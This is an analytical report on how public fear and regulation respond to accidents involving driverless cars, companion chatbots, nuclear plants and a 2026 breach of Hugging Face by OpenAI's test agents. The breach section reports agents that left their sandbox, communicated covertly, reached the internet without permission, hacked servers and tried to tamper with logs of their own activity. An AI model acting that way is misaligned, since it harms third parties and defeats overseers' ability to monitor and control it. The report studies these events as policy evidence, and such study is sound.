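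It is much harder to say whether the distrust would turn into dread, or how long it would last. To test this, researchers could describe an AI disaster to one group, an equally deadly industrial accident to a second, and no disaster to a third. They would vary the number of deaths and the likelihood of a repetition, because people who neglect probability should want the same ban whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. They would ask about particular rules and their drawbacks, including the loss of AI tools that participants use. They would also question the same people again six months later, since views could change before a law is passed.

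## Deaths and injuries linked to driverless cars and chatbots

No AI accident has yet killed hundreds of people. But driverless cars have killed or injured a few, and families have blamed chatbots for suicides. Regulators have had time to respond to both, so we can examine what they did when the victims were identifiable and few people had died.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if needed. The software detected Herzberg but could not tell whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The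 software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

Most of the blame fell on the employee. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. They said Herzberg's impairment had contributed to the crash as well.

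Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber also stopped testing in Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). The Arizona broadcaster AZPM reported that other companies slowed down too.

New rules came more slowly and were milder. In November 2019 the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked federal regulators to review the safety of test vehicles before allowing them on public roads, and asked states to require companies to have a plan for inattentive operators. Federal regulators did not require companies to report crashes until 2021.

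Investors also kept funding the industry. Honda and SoftBank put $5 billion into Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, in the same year as the crash, according to Insurance Journal. Uber resumed limited testing that December and sold its driverless-car business two years later. By then the business had lost a lot of money and the pandemic had reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides, so the crash was at most one of the reasons for the sale.

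### The crash in San Francisco and Cruise's account of it

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Cruise later acknowledged that the taxi's software had misclassified this as a side collision and pulled the car forward, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. According to a summary by the engineer Dan Luu, the DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed that the car moved after the first impact, and that the video Cruise played for officials stopped before the dragging.

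Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Some employees had known about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the crash to regulators the next day. Those colleagues found out while watching the video at the meeting, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had meant to show the whole video but the internet connection was poor, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's leaders then did not correct their public statement because they were preoccupied with showing that a human driver had caused the crash.

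Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, but did not find that anyone had intended to mislead regulators (summarised in IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. An innocent explanation became harder to believe in November 2024, when Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

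Cruise never carried paying passengers without a driver again. Its senior managers left, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. Both would have been smaller problems if Cruise had not lost a year.

### Did public fear drive the response?

The motoring association AAA regularly asks American drivers whether they are afraid of self-driving cars.

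| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, the month after the Tempe crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024, three months after the San Francisco crash | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear rose by ten points after Herzberg's death, too large a change to be chance in surveys of about 1,000 people. It was still high the following year, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, an article on Cars.com. Fear had been even higher in early 2017, so the crash reversed two-thirds of a recent decline rather than creating a new fear.

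After the San Francisco crash there was no rise at all. The jump to 68%, which Teslarati reports, came from a survey that AAA published seven months before the crash. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) gives the later figure of 66%, and by 2025 it had fallen to 61%, according to InsideEVs. (It is safer to compare neighbouring years than distant ones. Only 7% of drivers were unsure in 2018 but 25% were in 2024, which suggests that AAA changed how it ran the survey.)

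The crash that frightened people therefore drew a milder official response than the one that did not. The better explanation for Cruise's suspension is that regulators could no longer trust what the company told them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran robotaxis in the same city under the same regulators and kept its permits. If officials had given in to dread of driverless cars, they would have had little reason to spare Waymo.

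The AAA surveys asked about self-driving cars in general, so the rise in fear after the Tempe crash was a real spillover in opinion. Regulators did not act on it, however, which qualifies the experiments on spillover. California grants permits to each company separately, so officials can punish one firm without deciding anything about the rest.

### Waymo's expansion and the freeway ban

CBS News reported that California's DMV enlarged Waymo's operating area in November 2025, when the company was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. In August 2026, the state's utilities commission approved a further expansion that included Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

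Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that comfort with robotaxis had declined, although comfort with automated trains had increased. Few people were judging from experience, as only 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

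Waymo's safety record probably helped it more than public opinion did. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

An outside check broadly supports Waymo's own figures, which deserve some suspicion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removed duplicate and trivial reports from federal crash data and compared the rest with human crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. There were 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. A Hunter College report in July 2026 claimed that Waymo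 had a worse record in New York than other hired cars, but its researchers have since retracted that comparison (Nessen, 2026).

There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national average of about 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles, only about four deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven. That is too few to measure a reduction with any precision, so estimates of lives saved usually assume that deaths fall by about the same proportion as injuries.

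California restricted Waymo over a particular fault despite the company's good average safety record. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars kept driving into closed construction zones, and brought them back from late July. On November 5, three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Nobody had been hurt, but on November 11 the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), but still provided over half a million rides a week on other streets.

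California's freeway ban seems reasonable despite the 82% figure. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets and leaves freeways out of the human benchmark, so the figure is weak evidence of their safety there. The company had also tried to correct the fault once and failed. Construction workers stand close to fast traffic, so California had good reason to act before a car hit one. The ban covers only freeways and ends when Waymo can show that its cars recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. It would be much harder to defend if California kept it in place long after that.

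Regulation in California has become stricter in some ways and looser in others. New state rules allow emergency officials to order driverless cars out of an area, and set standards for the remote staff who assist the cars. The same rules allow driverless trucks on the roads, as the title of the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* indicates. Federal agencies are investigating a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school, and the company has issued six recalls, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

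### How many lives does delay cost?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, every year of delay leads to more deaths, as closing a reactor does when coal replaces it. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many more before the Tempe crash, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their results.

In one scenario, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators insist on near perfection, so sales don't begin until 2040. People then adopt the cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

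The model shows clearly why an early start matters. Cars that are only slightly safer save few lives at first, but they improve with practice, and replacing the cars already on the road takes decades. Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all.

But no regulator imposed a 20-year delay after Tempe or San Francisco. The cars in the first scenario did not exist in 2020 either, mainly because companies couldn't yet build them. So the 520,000 deaths are an estimate of the effect of an extreme policy, not the toll of any response to a real crash. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and says he had no influence on the work.

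Washington, DC, required a safety study by late 2022, missed its own deadline and still did not allow driverless taxis in March 2026. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, by advocates of the technology, estimates that the delay leads to about four deaths a year. It starts from the city's 52 road deaths in 2024, assumes that driverless cars would cover 10% of all miles, and applies the 85% reduction in injury crashes that an early study found for Waymo (52 × 0.1 × 0.85 = 4.4). If driverless cars did all the driving, the estimate would be 44.

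The estimate of four a year is probably too high. Road deaths in the city fell to about 25 in 2025, and using that figure would halve the estimate. The dashboard's count also starts in January 2023, as if a full fleet had been available then, but Waymo did not begin testing in the city until April 2024. The city missed its deadline before the San Francisco crash, so dread after that crash cannot have started the delay.

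How much driverless taxis improve safety depends as much on which trips they replace as on how safe they are. Streetsblog (2026) argues that Waymo's rides have not replaced the dangerous trips people make in their own cars. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus or a taxi with a sober professional driver gains less than one who would have driven home drunk. Zipper (2026) objects more broadly to the argument that regulation kills people by delaying the technology, and The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* criticises the "moral arithmetic" behind that argument.

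Supporters can fairly reply, as de Rugy (2026) observes in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, that nobody will ever learn the name of someone who got home safely because a machine was driving. Deaths prevented this way are statistical, like deaths from coal smoke. She also sees protecting drivers' jobs as a motive for delay, one unrelated to dread.

The effect of Cruise's suspension on deaths and injuries is unknown, because the company's mileage is missing from the federal data and the insurance institute could not work out its crash rate. As a rough upper limit, if Cruise had driven 10 million miles in the following year and been as safe as Waymo, it would have prevented about 31 injury crashes, two of them serious, by Waymo's figures. Cruise may well have been less safe, since one of its cars had just dragged a pedestrian and the company had concealed it. The loss of a competitor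 that might have improved would be a greater harm, but nobody has estimated it. On this evidence, the suspension was not an overreaction.

### Suicides and lawsuits over chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

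Theories of dread predict a weak response to cases like these, because the deaths come one at a time and people choose to use chatbots and can stop. General worry about AI did not visibly increase after the first lawsuit. In Pew's surveys, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50% were in June 2025.

Lawmakers still acted, and quickly by the standards of technology regulation. New York began requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts in November 2025. California had passed a similar law the month before, a year after Garcia's lawsuit. California's law also makes companies remind children every three hours to take a break and lets people who are harmed sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*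 (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

A political response therefore does not require dread. The victims were children, their parents spoke in public, and the lawsuits quoted the conversations, so voters could picture what had happened. Hazards that kill without leaving such a record, such as air pollution, rarely draw a similar response.

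The theory may do better at predicting how far governments go. On the day he signed California's law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, saying it could amount to a total ban on children using chatbots. Public dread of chatbots might have made that veto harder. But technology companies had also lobbied against the bill, so this one veto is weak evidence for the theory.

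It is hard to know how many deaths chatbots have caused. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion AI users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to one shortly beforehand. Transcripts of individual conversations are therefore better evidence of harm than the number of such deaths. Chatbots may also have persuaded some people to seek help, but those cases do not lead to lawsuits.

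For the same reason, nobody can yet say whether the new laws are worthwhile. Break reminders and crisis procedures are cheap, so preventing even a few deaths would justify them, though it is unclear whether they prevent any. Keeping teenagers off a service altogether is riskier, because some would lose a source of comfort and others would find a less careful chatbot. Character.AI did this itself in November 2025, when it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations.

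Almost all of this pressure has fallen on particular companies and on companion chatbots, rather than on AI as a whole. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions the lawsuits, but the company had also given up its younger users and had to compete with much larger firms, so it is not clear that the deaths caused the bankruptcy. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform at auction. If the court approves the sale, the service will continue without the accounts of users under 18.

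## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, although no employee had told them to. Nobody died and the damage was small, but the breach is the closest thing so far to a famous accident with frontier AI (the most capable models). Driverless cars and companion chatbots had given people reasons to distrust particular products, but the breach raised a worry about the whole industry, because every leading company trains and tests such models.

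### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had lowered their usual safeguards for the test. The model most responsible for the breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release. Tens of thousands of copies, called agents, each worked on a separate task, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

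The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and the company shut out the last of them on July 13. An independent review found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's own customers lost nothing. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, says that neither Hugging Face nor its customers suffered major damage.

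OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal system, which OpenAI rebuilt before resuming the tests. OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI told the public the next day.

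Other organisations then found similar failures. On July 30, OpenAI's rival Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of its 122 runs. In September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June.

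The breach therefore had a high signal value relative to the harm it did. Three organisations had the same kind of failure within a few months, which suggests a problem with how the industry trains and tests models, so people had good reason to distrust other developers as well as OpenAI. The failures are weaker evidence about public products, which normally run with more safeguards.

### Alarm in the press and doubts about it

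Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) called the news "terrifying" and asked whether it would finally bring regulation. To people who study AI risk, a "warning shot" is an incident that is survivable but serious enough to count as evidence of worse to come. After OpenAI and the independent reviewers published their reports in late August, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked the episode "among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI".

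OpenAI called the breach a warning shot "for us and for the world", whereas the spokesmen at Three Mile Island had tried to reassure people.

Some experts thought that talk of rogue AI let the company off too lightly. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University in effect replied that the models' cleverness was worrying regardless of who was to blame, because as far as anyone could tell they had carried out the attack by themselves. Both can be right, because OpenAI chose the test conditions but no person chose the attack.

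Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who said the models had pursued the goal they were given in an unexpected way and showed no sign of trying to mislead anyone. That assessment was reasonable on July 22, but investigators later found that some agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity.

It is harder to tell how much of this reached people who do not follow AI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied, and in September 80,000 Hours still thought it deserved more attention than it had received. Both wanted people to take the breach more seriously, so they are not neutral judges. But the breach lacked most of what makes an accident memorable. There were no pictures, no evacuation and no grieving parents,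 and the victim was a technology company that few people outside the industry use. The breach fits the part of dread about control much better than the part about death.

### Did fear rise?

Two pollsters asked the same questions before and after the breach and got different results. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans thought in September that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Quinnipiac's March release reported that views of AI had already soured by then, and the breach does not seem to have made them worse on this measure.

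Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up from 60% in December 2025. The share who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on tripled over the same period.

| Navigator Research survey | AI among top five priorities |
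|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

The increase in the table is too large to be due to chance, but its timing does not fit a sudden fright over the breach. By August, a few weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the figure had risen only four points in eight months, and it then rose another ten points in two months. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress, and candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections. The breach may have influenced voters indirectly by prompting some of these events. Even in October, 61% of Americans chose inflation and the cost of living as a priority, nearly three times as many as chose AI.

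People who used AI frequently were not much less willing to regulate it. They were more often hopeful than anxious, but 62% wanted more regulation.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm by themselves. More people chose humans, by 52% to 33%, although the breach was an example of the second danger. Seventy-three percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but without an earlier answer to the same question, there is no way to tell whether that concern had risen.

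Several other surveys can't reliably show whether the breach changed public opinion, because different pollsters asked different questions before and after it. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% held that view in May, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives 64% for late September. This difference is not good evidence that the breach calmed people down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found in May, two months before the breach, that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Navigator Research's October result was almost the same, at 66%, but that doesn't establish that opinion stayed the same. The Annenberg survey does show that a large majority already favored regulation before the breach.

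A September 14 YouGov poll found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov reported that this fear had already grown during 2025, so some of them were probably worried before the breach.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) finds that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. It is unclear whether Gallup asked before or after the July breach. The share was 40% in 2023, so it can move by eight or nine points without a famous accident.

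The best test of whether the breach changed public opinion will come when Pew repeats a question it asked in the last week of June, just before the breach. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of adults in that survey were more concerned than excited about AI, the same as in 2023. Among adults under 30, concern had already risen from 39% in 2024 to 55%, so a further rise among them would be weak evidence that the breach had an effect.

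The polls so far show that AI became a more important political issue and that support for regulation grew somewhat, but not that the breach caused either change or that dread of AI increased.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

Politicians responded faster than public opinion did. On July 31, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Ogles (2026), the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter was mild. Ogles wrote that safety, security and innovation had to coexist, and he worried that safeguards on AI models could get in the way of people defending their networks.

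State governments responded more harshly. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that Alabama opened its own investigation on August 24.

Thirty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions on August 10. In it, they also called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules to prevent a similar incident. OpenAI replied on August 31 without the activity logs they had asked for, and Casar called the reply insufficient in a follow-up letter.

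In a letter of September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of restricting the independent audit. The same week Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he sent Altman 16 questions to answer by October 1 and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless".

Hawley gave two reasons for his investigation, the breach and the fact that Anthropic researchers had just said publicly that AI might kill everyone, as CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* describes. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* attributes a new high in bipartisan backlash that week to the researcher who had resigned. Hawley opened his investigation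 about seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement but within days of the resignation, so the warnings may have affected its timing more than the breach did.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI revealed its part in the attack. The breach therefore cannot have started the investigation, though it may have widened it.

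Florida had also sued OpenAI in June over other harms. On September 28, the state's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction, citing an Axios report that AI companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents. The next day, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach itself.

The White House did the least. Around the same time, leading AI companies signed a pledge with President Trump to regulate themselves. Walker notes that its rules were much like those the companies already followed, though Trump compared it to a constitution.

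The demands from the 15 states, Alabama's investigation and the House letters clearly followed from the breach. The FTC's investigation and Florida's lawsuit began before it, and Hawley's inquiry had a second cause. None of these actions is a rule. An inquiry can lead to one, but it can also end with only a report.

### Four bills and no law

By early December, members of Congress had made four major proposals on frontier AI, none of which has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the first three in the table, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) describes the fourth.

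| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Create a similar regulator and require its approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A group with one Republican backer | Create a similar regulator, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties |
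| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | Outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development |

The ban has the clearest link to the breach. Sanders and Casar cited the breach when they announced their bill on September 3, and Casar had spent the previous month questioning OpenAI about it. The FRONTIER Act revises an earlier version, so the breach may not have inspired it. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule closely fits the breach, since Hugging Face was a third party and the attack was unintended. This suggests a link, but lawyers had other reasons to worry about liability for AI agents.

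A stricter bill would not necessarily have been more likely to prevent the breach. OpenAI never meant to release the model chiefly responsible, so requiring approval before release would not by itself have stopped the attack. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the signs that OpenAI missed in May and early July. Pausing advanced development would probably have prevented the breach too, but it would have been far more disruptive than isolating the tests better.

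### The campaign against a ban on open-weight models

Part of the AI industry began lobbying before Congress had proposed anything. Companies feared that the government would respond to the breach by banning open-weight models, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Anyone can download and run these models, their developers cannot recall them, and users can sometimes remove the safeguards.

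On July 24, three days after OpenAI's announcement, many companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter against such a ban. OpenAI and Google signed later. On July 27, Nvidia and dozens of AI companies formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyberdefence.

A ban on open-weight models would have been an odd response to this accident, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack after a closed one refused to help. Nvidia cited this to argue that defenders need advanced AI they can run and adapt themselves.

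The case for restricting open-weight models was that they would soon be able to do what OpenAI's had done, and would be available to anybody, including people who wanted to cause harm. Many people in the field thought they were three to six months behind the best closed models. Anthropic did not join the alliance, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, before release.

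Axios reported on July 20, the day before OpenAI's announcement, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the leading Chinese models, so the threat of a ban did not come entirely from the breach. None of the four proposals would specifically ban open-weight models. It is unclear whether the campaign deserves credit for this, since nobody had introduced such a ban.

The campaign does show that lobbying after an accident can work against regulation as well as for it. The availability entrepreneurs Kuran and Sunstein describe spread alarm, but Nvidia and its allies used this accident to argue for wider access to AI. Other companies and their staff did spread alarm, and a week after OpenAI's announcement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the government for the means to slow AI development deliberately.

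The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says AI companies are trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Established companies do sometimes benefit from regulation that newcomers cannot afford to comply with. But OpenAI also paused its largest training run, an expensive step that makes it less likely the company is only pretending to be alarmed.

### Has the response done more harm than good?

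There is no new federal rule whose costs and benefits could be compared, so it is too early to judge whether regulators have overreacted. Companies, however, have changed their behavior. In August OpenAI restricted its models' internet access, isolated its tests more strictly and spent more on monitoring its agents. Like the repairs in the hypothetical nuclear plant example, these measures address the fault directly and leave the technology in use.

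The pause in training does more harm, because it delays whatever good the next models would have done. Nobody has estimated that loss. OpenAI said in August that the training run was still on hold, and in late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed poorly in safety tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to the public by early December, so the delay was short, at least for users.

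A slowdown could still do harm if OpenAI held back and less careful developers did not. Customers might then move to models with weaker safeguards, much as coal plants made up for idle reactors. There is no sign yet that this has happened on any scale. The small damage at Hugging Face is also a poor measure of the value of precautions, because a similar attack on a hospital or a bank might have been much worse. The case for precautions depends on how likely such an attack is.

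### Why five months is too short

It is too early to conclude that this accident, unlike the nuclear ones, will produce letters but no laws. Less than five months passed between the breach and early December 2026, and most of the important responses to nuclear accidents took longer.

| Accident | Response | Policy lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | Germany takes eight reactors offline | 4 days |
| Fukushima | Germany passes a law to close every reactor | 3½ months |
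| Fukushima | Japan's last operating reactor closes | 14 months |
| Chernobyl | Italians vote against nuclear power | Less than 2 years |
| Fukushima | Japan's new safety standards take effect | 28 months |
| Chernobyl | Germany passes its first phase-out law | 16 years, if Chernobyl was the cause |

Only the first two responses came within five months, and both were in Germany, where an earlier government had already written a plan to close the reactors. In Italy, all the plants were still legal five months after Chernobyl.

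The fastest responses also relied on powers that governments already had. German ministers could order reactors offline because the state licensed them, and California could suspend Cruise within 22 days because the company needed permits. No federal agency in the United States licenses AI models, so Congress would have to create that power first. That makes a long delay before regulation more likely for AI than it was for reactors.

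The congressional calendar adds to the delay. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until about July 2028, two years after the breach, and any harm they did would come after that.

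Delay might also end with Congress doing nothing. People lose interest in earthquake insurance as time passes after an earthquake, and if they treat AI the same way, their interest will fade before Congress acts. Navigator Research's surveys found that interest was still growing in October, but the uneven polls after Three Mile Island suggest that three months of growth is weak evidence about the next two years.

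If a strict law passes in 2028, it will be hard to show that the Hugging Face breach caused it. By then there will probably have been other incidents, and many voters may care more about their jobs, which 71% of Americans already expected AI to reduce when Pew asked them in June 2026. The law's supporters may well mention the breach in their speeches, as Sanders and Casar did, but showing that it caused the law would require evidence that the law could not have passed otherwise.

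## How nuclear and AI incidents are detected, reported and blamed

OpenAI did not realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, and Hugging Face had been unable to tell whose models they were. Nuclear accidents rarely leave such doubt, because anyone with the right instrument can measure radiation, and a reactor has a fixed address and a known owner. These differences affect how soon people hear of an accident and whom they hold responsible, so they may also affect how strongly the public reacts and whether distrust spreads to other companies.

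### How Sweden discovered Chernobyl

On the morning of April 28, 1986, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The staff first suspected a leak at the plant. But monitoring stations elsewhere in Sweden were also detecting radiation, the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident, but admitted one that evening, less than three days after the explosion at Chernobyl.

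In September 1986 governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If radioactive material from an accident could cross a border and endanger people, the country responsible must immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the agency, the countries at risk. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report. Governments comply partly because their neighbours would probably find out anyway.

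National rules cover much smaller events. An American plant that declares an emergency must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour. It has four or eight hours to report many lesser events, such as an unplanned emergency shutdown, and normally 60 days to send a full written report. Many of these events injure nobody and release no radioactive material.

Officials rate the more significant events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate each event on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation inside a plant, and the failure of safety systems even where no harm followed. The highest of the three ratings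 becomes the event's level. An event can therefore have a high level even if it did little harm. Three Mile Island is at level 5 because about half its core melted, although little radiation escaped.

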